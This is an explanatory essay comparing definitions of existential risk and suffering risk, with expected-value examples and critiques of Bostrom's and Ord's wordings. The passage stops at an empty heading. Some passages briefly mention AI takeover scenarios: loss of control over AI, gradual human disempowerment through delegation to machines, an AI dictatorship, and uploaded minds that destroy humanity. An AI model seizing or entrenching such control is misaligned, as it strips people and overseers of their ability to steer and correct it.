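# Existential risk and suffering risk: how they are defined and where they overlap

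## Lost value and created disvalue: the background

An existential risk is, roughly, a risk that humanity will die out early or lose for good most of what its future could have been worth. A suffering risk is, again roughly, a risk of suffering on a vast scale. Writers on the long-term future often shorten the terms to x-risk and s-risk, and sometimes use one where they mean the other. The two ideas differ in kind, though. An existential risk concerns value that never comes to exist, while a suffering risk concerns something bad that does. ("Humanity" here means intelligent life that began on Earth, so it includes any successors who are no longer *Homo sapiens*.)

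Two imagined futures illustrate the difference between lost value and created disvalue. In one, humanity goes extinct, nothing like it evolves again, and the universe contains no one who can feel anything. In the other, the universe is full of beings and nearly all of them are miserable. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) describes an extreme version of the second future, a world that contains only torment, cruelty and slaughter. Its victims are innocent and beg for death, and the scale exceeds anything that has happened on Earth. He adds that a somewhat less extreme version would still be horrible.

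An empty universe contains no happiness, friendship or knowledge, but also no pain. If it is bad, it is bad only by comparison with the flourishing universe that might have existed instead, whereas a universe full of misery is bad even without such a comparison.

Philosophers use "value" for whatever is good in itself, such as happiness, and "disvalue" for whatever is bad in itself, above all suffering. The absence of value is not itself disvalue, and much of the disagreement about existential risk is about how much this absence matters. Knutsson thinks it does not matter at all. He gives the example of a lifeless planet, and finds it unreasonable to call the planet's state a disaster or to say that it would be a disaster if the planet stayed that way.

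The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), thinks that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because they would destroy the future. He draws on Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The second war adds relatively few deaths, so nearly all of the additional loss Parfit counts is people who never live and things they never do. Anyone who agrees with Knutsson about the planet will give that loss much less weight.

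### Risks and catastrophes

A risk is the chance of a bad event, and a catastrophe is the event itself. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give the example of an asteroid that strikes the Earth and wipes out intelligent life. The strike would be an existential catastrophe, and the chance that it happens is an existential risk. Michael Aird, in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (2020), makes the same distinction for suffering. Some writers had used "s-risk" for the event as well as for its probability, so he proposed "suffering catastrophe" for the event. The difficulty in defining either kind of risk lies entirely in deciding which events count as catastrophes, since the risk is just the chance that one of them happens.

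The probability of a catastrophe, in this sense, depends on what people know at the time, so a risk can be real even if the catastrophe was never possible. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, discusses the first detonation of an atomic bomb, when there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the outcome had some probability given what was known then.

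Analysts generally measure how serious a risk is by multiplying its probability by its magnitude, as Baum (2009) notes in a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Measuring magnitude requires an ethical standard. Bostrom describes a risk as a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, so one has to choose a standard of evaluation before one can say how serious a risk is, or even that it is a risk. Knutsson agrees that the words "risk" and "disaster" contain a value judgement, so he writes of "purported" risks when he doubts that judgement. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a possible future and still disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

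### Adding up a future

The simplest measure of value is totalism. Greaves (2023) describes it in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs, as far as welfare is concerned, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Bostrom makes similar assumptions. He supposes that a person's life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. He presents these assumptions as a simplification that one could relax.

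Under those assumptions, the loss from extinction depends largely on how many future lives it would prevent. Bostrom estimates that the Earth alone could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of normal length, and that the number would be many orders of magnitude larger if humanity spread into space. Lives with more suffering than happiness lower the total, and enough of them would bring it far below zero, the value of an empty universe. A totalist therefore has reason to fear both of the futures described above, and to fear the populated one more if it contains enough misery.

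Greaves points out that "person-affecting" approaches, which tie an outcome's badness to its being bad for somebody, have less clear implications about extinction than totalism does. Suffering-focused views, another alternative to totalism, prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. The stronger that priority, the weaker the case that early extinction would be bad.

A single sum can also conceal a lot. A future may hold vast amounts of value and vast amounts of disvalue at once (a *mixed future*), and then it matters whether one looks at the two totals separately or only at the balance. Write V for a future's total value and D for its total disvalue. To get one number out of them, one needs an exchange rate, k: how many units of value it takes to outweigh one unit of disvalue. The net value of the future is then

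V − kD.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, describes a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy individuals and an event that creates 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy ones. Assume, for simplicity, that each happy being adds one unit of value and each unhappy being one unit of disvalue. If k, the weight on disvalue, is 1, the event lowers the net value by one part in ten billion. But it also creates a billion miserable beings for every human life in Bostrom's estimate for the Earth. The net value would fall to zero only if k were ten billion.

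Althaus and Gloor class the event as a suffering risk but not as an existential risk. These classifications are compatible because the first depends on the amount of suffering, which is enormous in absolute terms, and the second depends on how much of the future's value is lost, which is very little.

### Uncertain futures

Nobody knows which future will come about, so choosing between policies means choosing between probability distributions over possible futures. These are usually compared by their expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

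Suppose a flourishing future has a net value of 100 units and a 90 per cent chance of coming about. If the alternative is extinction, with a value of 0, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If the alternative is a miserable future with no value and 100 units of disvalue, the expected value at an exchange rate of 1 is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. The chance of the bad outcome is 10 per cent in both cases, but the expected loss doubles from 10 units to 20.

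| Prospect | Expected value, k = 1 | Expected value, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% flourishing, 10% extinction | 90 | 90 |
| 80% flourishing, 20% extinction | 80 | 80 |
| 90% flourishing, 10% misery | 80 | 40 |

At k = 1, a one-in-five chance of extinction and a one-in-ten chance of misery have the same expected value. Someone who accepts that value of k and cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. The probability of vast suffering still differs greatly, from zero in the first case to 10 per cent in the second. At k = 5, the chance of misery has the lower expected value, and at k = 9 its expected value is zero, the same as that of certain extinction.

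### Global catastrophic risk

The term "global catastrophic risk" often appears alongside these two. In their essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković (2008) use it loosely for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would, even if some region of the world escaped it. They leave the range between those figures vague and see no need for a precise cut-off, though Baum takes the threshold to be roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars.

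This threshold is far lower than the one for an existential catastrophe. Bostrom observes that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust are barely visible on a graph of world population over the twentieth century. They were global catastrophes by any reasonable standard, but humanity's long-term prospects survived them. In an earlier paper, he writes that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade would be extremely horrible but "endurable" in his technical sense, because humanity could eventually recover. A pandemic with 10 million deaths is also far below the cosmic scale that writers on suffering risk have in mind.

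An existential or suffering catastrophe need not be a global catastrophe, at least on Bostrom and Ćirković's wording, even though the bar for a global catastrophe is lower. They measure a disaster by deaths and economic damage, which is sensible for one that strikes the present generation but does not track the worth of the whole future or the amount of suffering in it. Aird cites an example from Toby Ord in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, and do not realise their mistake. Almost everything of worth could vanish in this way with no spike in deaths and no economic damage, and the people alive at the time might even welcome it. Suffering can likewise reach a vast scale among animals or digital minds while human beings stay safe and rich.

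Usage varies, and Aird mentions another definition of global catastrophic risk, based on permanent changes to civilisation's course, that might include every existential catastrophe.

### How the two ideas developed

Speculation about human extinction from natural causes is about two centuries old. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) trace it through novels and poems of the early nineteenth century and then through scientists' warnings after the Second World War. They date existential risk studies as a unified field only to the early 2000s. They describe its first phase as transhumanist, meaning that its authors hoped technology would turn human beings into something better. That hope helps explain why the founding definition of existential risk covered more than extinction.

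In 2002 Bostrom defined existential risk to include both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In the same paper he called even the worst disasters in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", partly because they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. He was therefore already considering total suffering, though his definition did not mention it. His 2013 article revised his classification of existential risks and argued at length for preventing them on the basis of expected value. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed defining existential risk in terms of expected value, and added a hopeful counterpart, the chance of something extremely good.

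Meanwhile, a smaller group had been writing about suffering. Althaus and Gloor credit Brian Tomasik with essentially coining the term "suffering risk" in a 2013 essay. In a 2016 piece published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, they objected that Bostrom's definition lumps events that lead to vast suffering together with events that merely end humanity or hold it back, and they wanted separate names for the two. Max Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for an audience new to the subject, instead presented suffering risks as the worst existential risks, those whose outcomes remove everything valuable and also bring a great deal of disvalue. Sotala and Gloor (2017) took the subject into an academic journal with *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*.

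*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) brought existential risk to a general readership. Ord kept the idea of lost potential and explained the loss as lock-in, in which humanity becomes stuck with a bad set of futures. These may be a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. Greaves (2023) surveyed the competing definitions and tentatively favoured one based on expected value. She reported that most of the literature still defined existential catastrophe by the loss of potential.

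## Existential risk as extinction or lost potential

The simplest definition equates an existential catastrophe with human extinction. Greaves starts from this definition and finds two faults. The first is that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. If humanity lasted as long as the laws of thermodynamics allow, its end would not be a catastrophe anyone had reason to plan against. The bad outcome is dying out early, so the definition needs to specify "premature" extinction.

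The other fault is the reference to a species. If people's distant descendants evolved so much that a biologist would call them a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nothing need have gone wrong. Greaves takes the same view of a takeover by enhanced posthumans, artificial intelligences or a mutated competitor, provided the newcomers share the two traits that set humans apart from other animals on Earth, an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to build advanced technology. She therefore replaces "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life".

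Adding "on Earth" to the definition would be a mistake, since location has no moral importance in itself. If the Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets, there would be no existential catastrophe. The extinction of all life that originated on Earth would still be a catastrophe, even if an unrelated alien civilisation survived elsewhere. Greaves ends up defining existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Even this definition has an awkward case, because machines that feel nothing might replace humanity and then create vast numbers of happy beings of some other kind, which she thinks need not be a catastrophe.

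The repaired definition still leaves out much of what worries people who study existential risk. Greaves gives examples in which humanity survives but the total welfare of the future falls massively. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level and permanently end advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in very poor conditions. Extreme climate change might permanently lower the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer.

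Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for a disaster that humanity survives. She keeps the word for continuity, and suggests that the broader notion does concern the existence of something, a flourishing future. She also points out that the broader notion is useful to people who doubt that extinction would be very bad, since they may still regard permanent global tyranny as one of the worst possible catastrophes.

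### Bostrom's and Ord's wordings

Most writers have broadened the definition to include the loss of humanity's potential. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could annihilate all intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 article reworded the two parts as "premature extinction" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord combined the two parts in 2020, defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

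| | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose future? | Earth-originating intelligent life | the same | "humanity", in a similarly broad sense |
| Which extinctions? | any | premature ones | not mentioned; covered as lost potential |
| Must the loss be permanent? | yes | yes | yes, but only in his discussion |
| How large a loss? | drastic | drastic | the greater part of the potential |
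| Potential for what? | not stated | desirable development | left open on purpose |

Ord uses "humanity" to mean more than *Homo sapiens*, though the word looks narrower than Bostrom's phrase. Michael Aird quotes Ord's reasons for choosing it in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, an explainer for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. Ord singles out humans because they are the only known beings that respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones who can look at the world and decide to do what is best. He counts the effects of their actions on animals and other beings towards what humanity achieves. He also counts any new kinds of moral agent that humanity gives rise to as part of humanity.

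Aird considers defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential for value in the universe, without mentioning humanity. Human extinction might then not count, because value could still come from another intelligent species that evolved on Earth after people had died out or left, or from intelligent aliens, which may exist. Aird prefers Ord's definition, even though it has the opposite odd implication that an existential catastrophe could in theory turn out not to be very bad. He also has a minor objection to Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life". It would include a species that became intelligent long after humans had gone, yet Bostrom himself writes that such a species' fate would not strictly be part of humanity's future. Aird therefore writes "humanity or its descendants".

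Ord's definition does not mention extinction because he thinks it doesn't need to, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent for this reason. But they are equivalent only if humanity's future has some value to lose. Premature extinction qualifies by definition under Bostrom's wording, while under Ord's it qualifies because it destroys humanity's potential. A thorough pessimist about the future could deny that extinction destroys anything of value.

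Bostrom and Ord also give different accounts of when extinction comes too early. Bostrom calls it premature if it happens before "technological maturity", by which he means a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Ord does not count extinction as too early if humanity has already fulfilled its potential, whatever that potential turns out to be.

Permanence is harder to define. The philosopher Phil Torres thinks the requirement is too strong. He points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) that a disaster that crippled civilisation for billions of years would not count if civilisation eventually recovered. The strength of this objection depends on what follows the recovery. If a far longer and better period followed, most of humanity's potential would have survived, and it seems right not to count the disaster. But very little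 potential would be left if recovery came just before humanity's end. Ord's definition can handle that case because it requires only that most of the potential be lost, and it allows for a remote chance of recovery.

He leaves the exact threshold vague. In Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Aird suggests writing "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, since "destruction" on its own might suggest that nothing remains. He calls smaller permanent losses non-existential trajectory changes. An event that permanently destroyed 40 per cent of humanity's potential would be in this group, but it would still be worse than anything in recorded history if the future is as large as Bostrom thinks.

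None of the three wordings requires a sudden disaster. Ord dates a slow catastrophe to its point of no return, so climate change could destroy humanity's potential this century even if the worst effects came much later. If humanity's potential is much greater than anything it has achieved so far, he would also count an irrevocable decision to give up technological progress as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody would be worse off than before. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but the damage to its later life may be immense.

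### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom's first classification of existential risks, from 2002, borrowed its imagery from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper instead of a bang. A "bang" is a relatively sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In a "crunch", humans survive but can never become "posthumans", beings with greatly enhanced minds and bodies. In a "shriek", they do become posthuman, but only in an extremely narrow range of the forms that would be possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably declines until almost nothing of value remains.

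The 2013 article replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the dividing line, and gave the classes plainer names:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Civilisation may collapse for good, level off far below what is feasible, or go through an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.
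- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. People may never put the technology to good use, or they may use it well at first in a society that is bound to decay.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and then something permanently ruins them.

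Bostrom notes that the criteria for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, so someone who knew all the facts about a future could tell whether it contained either without taking a view on ethics. The criteria for flawed realisation and subsequent ruination are evaluative, because applying them requires judging how much of the possible value a civilisation has realised and whether its prospects are good.

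Even so, values influenced the choice of descriptive criteria. Bostrom chose technological maturity because a civilisation at that level could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. Greaves describes the general procedure as replacing an evaluative concept with a description that picks out the important cases, given the writer's own moral and factual beliefs. For people with other beliefs, the description may pick out the wrong cases. For example, a suffering-focused philosopher can agree with Bostrom that a future counts as permanent stagnation and still welcome that future.

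Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including those that would be relatively benign on some theories of value. He also says it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad or that reducing existential risk is right. One catastrophe might, for example, prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain. If a painless extinction prevented an endless tyranny, both would be existential catastrophes by his definition, and it would make sense to prefer the extinction.

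### Scope and severity

Bostrom also places existential risks on a grid, which has six boxes in the 2002 version. The vertical axis is scope, the size of the group at risk, which can be personal, local or global. The horizontal axis is intensity, which can be "endurable" or "terminal". A terminal risk either kills its victims or irreversibly takes away most of their chance to live as they wish. For one person, this could be a life sentence or permanent severe brain damage, and for a people, it could be permanent enslavement. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

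By 2013, the grid's horizontal axis had become "severity", and "crushing" had replaced "terminal" for harms that cause death or drastically and permanently reduce the quality of life. Scope had also gained two levels, "trans-generational" for risks that affect humanity for many generations and "pan-generational" for those that affect all or nearly all future generations.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing | (Hellish) |
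|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Cosmic) | | | | |
| Pan-generational | loss of one Picasso painting | loss of cultural heritage | existential risk | |
| Trans-generational | loss of one beetle species | a dark age | ageing | |
| Global | 0.01 °C of warming | thinning of the ozone layer | short-lived global tyranny | |
| Local | one more car in the traffic | recession in one country | genocide | |
| Personal | loss of one hair | theft of a car | fatal car crash | |

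Bostrom puts the outermost labels, "cosmic" and "hellish", in brackets and gives no examples of either. Judging by their positions, "cosmic" means wider in scope than all the generations of humanity, and "hellish" means more severe than death or a ruined life. He defines existential risks as *at least* pan-generational and *at least* crushing, so the category has no upper limit on scope or severity.

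Torres found a flaw in the scope axis of a 2008 version that remains in the 2013 version. "Personal", "local" and "global" refer to space, whereas "trans-generational" refers to time, so one event can fit both kinds of label. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, was local, but several generations have lived with its effects. A harmful heritable mutation may affect only one person at any given moment but a great many over the centuries. Ageing, by contrast, kills people everywhere but leaves the population intact. Torres proposes measuring scope in space and time separately, and defining an existential risk as one that is global, trans-generational and terminal in intensity.

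### Unclear terms and a contested ideal

More seriously, Torres complains that terms in Bostrom's 2002 definition are vague. If people died out in a long volcanic winter and chimpanzees survived, it is unclear whether "intelligent life" would have survived, since chimpanzees are surely intelligent to some degree. It doesn't help to reply that the planet's potential would be much lower with chimpanzees in charge, because "potential" is no clearer. A transhumanist may take it to mean growth in knowledge, wealth and population, while an anarcho-primitivist may think humanity will reach its full potential only by going back to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no fact that could settle the dispute between them.

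The 2002 definition also faces what Torres calls the problem of bad extinction. In this scenario, scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. It makes many copies of itself, which share his beliefs and rapidly become far more intelligent than any human. The copies destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Because they are intelligent life that originated on Earth and their potential is intact, the 2002 definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe. Torres finds this unacceptable and proposes defining the threatened group as the present population or any future population "that we care about".

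The word "desirable", which the 2002 wording lacks, gives Bostrom a partial answer. If the extremists' civilisation contains little of real worth, it is a flawed realisation and therefore an existential catastrophe. If it is as good as anything humans could have built, Bostrom has to say that their crime, however monstrous, did not destroy humanity's potential in his sense. Some readers will find that intolerable and others correct, depending on whether they care about particular beings or about how much value there is. Torres's version takes the particular beings into account, but people who care about different populations will disagree about which events are existential catastrophes, and the definition allows a group to care only about its own kind.

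In a later critique, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) challenge the ideal of the future behind the standard definitions. They argue that the definitions belong to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that one should maximise total well-being) and a strong form of longtermism, the view that in some situations people should choose whatever is best for the far future. Their most telling example is a humanity that lives sustainably and equitably for another billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's criteria this is permanent stagnation, which puts it in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to object to treating the two outcomes as morally equivalent.

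Bostrom can say that some existential catastrophes are much worse than others, but he must still call a billion good years a drastic failure. Only someone who gives great weight to the far larger populations or richer lives of a more advanced civilisation will agree. Cremer and Kemp argue that such people are rare. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians can be only a fraction of those. They acknowledge that this does not make the view false, but they object to analysing everyone's risks on the basis of one view that few people hold.

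Ord's wording mentions no particular ideal, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that it is neutral in practice. He counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and they take such a collapse to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture. Anyone who hopes humanity will settle the stars will agree with him, but Cremer and Kemp see no obvious reason why a person who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should. They prefer Bostrom's approach in one respect, because he states his values openly and readers can reject them.

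Their remaining objection is that the definition is vague about how large a loss of potential has to be, how likely it must be to last, and how probable the whole event must be before an analyst should treat it as an existential risk. Two careful analysts could therefore apply the same definition to the same hazard and reach opposite conclusions. Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague, which concedes the point. But many useful concepts have vague boundaries, and the vagueness causes no trouble with an event such as total extinction.

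### Keeping options open

Bostrom replies to the charge about ideals in his 2013 article. He suggests that people's present understanding of value may be confused, and that they may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, it is important to preserve humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. A later humanity with great powers and a disposition to use them wisely would probably do better than any plan people could draw up now. On this argument, technological maturity is desirable mainly because it would be useful for many different ends.

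He illustrates the point with a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, there would still be an existential risk, because people might choose a dismally flawed future that looked best to them.

Ord goes further and declines to say how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. He wants humanity to reach "existential security" first, meaning a state in which existential risk is low, and then to take its time over a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. His definition is supposed to be usable by people who have not yet settled that question. (One way to make it more precise, by reading potential as expected value, brings it close to the definition that Greaves prefers.)

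Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first knowing what that potential is. But they concede that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good futures at once, and that almost no one would want to live through a nuclear winter. These concessions partly answer their objection, because people who disagree about the ideal future can still agree on some of the dangers.

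Dystopias are harder, because calling a lasting social order dystopian already requires a judgement about what is good. People cannot postpone that judgement until the Long Reflection, because they need it to avoid falling into a dystopia before then. They also cannot aim to keep every option open, because some options are terrible. Bostrom and Ord therefore need at least a rough agreement about which futures are worth keeping available. People may easily agree to rule out a regime that enslaves nearly everyone, but agreement may be impossible on one of Ord's own examples, a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, because the believers would think it fulfilled humanity's potential.

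The argument from open options also affects whether the billion quiet years count as an existential catastrophe. If people could resume technological progress whenever they liked, they would still have their options, even if they never used them. Convergence Analysis distinguishes this case, in which humanity has potential but never uses it well, from an existential catastrophe, and Ord likewise refers only to giving up progress irrevocably. Bostrom's description of permanent stagnation requires only that humanity never reaches maturity. Read literally, it includes societies that could resume progress but never do, although his own argument gives him no reason to worry about them.

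### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Many people still use "existential risk" to mean the risk of extinction. In 2015 Torres considered this the more common use, and quoted the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which defined such a risk as a threat to the existence of the whole species. Cremer and Kemp say the media have repeatedly misreported Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years as a chance of extinction. They propose studying extinction risk separately from the ethics of different futures. Aird advises only that people who mean extinction say "extinction".

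Some recent papers on artificial intelligence keep the broader meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe to distinguish a "strict" loss of control over AI, which is extremely harmful and permanent, from less absolute forms.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the broad meaning into three outcomes that the phrase "eliminate humanity" tends to blur. In biological extinction, no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. In irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilisation, with no realistic way to regain it. Disempowerment could happen gradually as institutions delegate more decisions to machines, even if people remained numerous, healthy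 and rich.

Each outcome needs separate evidence. A disaster could kill billions without causing extinction, and a collapse that had lasted for centuries might still be reversible. A low chance of recovery does not prove that recovery is impossible. The probabilities of the three outcomes cannot simply be added, because the outcomes can overlap. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 30 per cent if they never occurred together, about 27 per cent if they were independent, and 10 per cent if they always occurred together.

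Sienicki and Sienicki's strict biological definition brings back the problem that led Greaves to drop the word "species". They classify extinction as existential on the assumption that no successor would carry on humanity's prospects, and say that anyone who expects such a successor would have to revise the classification.

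## Existential catastrophe as lost expected value

Definitions based on lost potential do not make clear how much it matters if a civilisation still has a very small chance of recovering from a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate the problem with two imagined regimes. In the first, a totalitarian government takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Bostrom's definition rightly dates the catastrophe to the takeover, because most of the damage had been done before the eruption.

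The other regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, so it is unclear whether this takeover causes the *permanent* loss of potential that Bostrom's definition requires. If it doesn't, the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, although people have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent any existential catastrophe. If it does, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary.

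Greaves discusses a similar case, which she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". The regime's structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. Such small chances may be hard to rule out even for a ruler that never ages. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a 2026 essay on priorities for the long-term future, one commenter points out that rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random. Over enough time, an AI dictator's random choices might open a way out.

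Whether the takeover reduces humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. On one reading, which Ord mentions in an endnote, it means the value of the best future still possible. The escape hatch keeps that future possible, so on this reading the takeover doesn't reduce humanity's potential. Greaves accepts that the hatch is a good feature of the situation, but not that it stops the takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

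She also doubts that potential in this sense ever falls. Someone who skips a party where they could have met their soulmate might still meet them some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. Counting only realistic possibilities would already rely on probabilities, because a possibility is realistic only if it is probable enough.

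### A large fraction of expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0. Before the takeover, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of flourishing and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, so the expected value is 60. Suppose also that life under the regime is worth nothing on balance, and that escaping it would restore the earlier odds. With a 1 per cent chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 1 per cent of 60, or 0.6.

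| Situation | Best future still possible | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 60 |
| Under the regime, with a 1% chance of escape | 100 | 0.6 |
| If the escape route closes | 0 | 0 |
| If the escape succeeds | 100 | 60 |

The takeover destroys 99 per cent of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone later escapes. If the escape route closes, the remaining 0.6 is lost, which is another existential catastrophe. Someone who looked only at the best possible future would count only the closing of the route as a catastrophe and miss the much greater loss from the takeover.

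Two events can both be existential catastrophes even though one destroys a hundred times as much expected value as the other, because the definition measures each loss against what was left just before it. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how much effort prevention deserves. Before the takeover, reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth 0.594 units, almost as much as people under the regime would gain by saving an escape route that was otherwise certain to close.

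An event can be an existential catastrophe on this definition even if humanity comes through it unharmed. Responding to the online announcement of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one reader suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a past example, saying that about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Another doubted that an event from which humanity had recovered could have removed most of the expected value. The reply was that the expected value was low at the time because extinction was very likely, even though humanity later recovered.

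Another reader was unsure whether losing a very unlikely but extremely good future would be a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000 units, and otherwise the future will be worth 10. The expected value is 109.9. An event that rules out the better future reduces this to 10, a loss of 91 per cent, although it doesn't affect the future that was by far the most likely. The reply was that Bostrom has exactly this kind of case in mind, because a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for much of the future's expected value. Anyone who denies that such a loss is a catastrophe is probably objecting to expected value as a guide to choice under uncertainty. Greaves allows for this, and says that people who favour another decision theory can substitute its measure of a prospect's value.

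Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean whatever people care about and want in the world, so their definition doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, but people with different values will apply it differently. One critic of their report suggested that, for Christians, an irrefutable discovery that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp regard definitions based on expected value as very similar to Bostrom's, but more abstract. Using probabilities helps with the question of permanence but doesn't settle which futures are worth having.

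### Existential eucatastrophes

If the escape succeeds, the expected value rises from 0.6 to 60. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the chance of one an "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn that often comes near the end of a fairy tale. In these terms, the regime's takeover was an existential catastrophe and the escape from it an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves notes that, given the evidence at the time, avoiding the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice, and that its effects turned out to be far less bad than expected.

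The origin of life may have been an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. The rise of multicellular life and the rise of intelligence may also have been eucatastrophes, if they were not inevitable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the same of getting past any "great filter", an unlikely step on which everything later depends. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a possible past example and the settlement of space as a possible future one.

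Greaves uses a simple model to examine whether failing to achieve a eucatastrophe must itself be a catastrophe. To add numbers to the model, suppose that the expected value is 100 if humanity settles space, 10 if it never does, and 0 if it goes extinct now. If the chance of settlement is one half, the present expected value is 55. Settlement would raise it by 45 and permanent failure to settle would lower it by 45, so any action that makes settlement more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

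The symmetry disappears if one result is already nearly certain. With a 95 per cent chance of settlement, the expected value is 95.5 units, so failure would lower it by 85.5 and success would raise it by only 4.5. The symmetry may also fail because "event" normally means something that happens at a particular time. Founding the first self-sufficient colony is an event, but never founding one is not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord likewise find it more natural to say that a lifeless planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

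Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people are already working to increase existential hope by preparing the world for whatever obstacles may come. Greaves doesn't see why such preparation should count as increasing hope in particular. If the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them indirectly reduces existential risk.

### Judging before or after the fact

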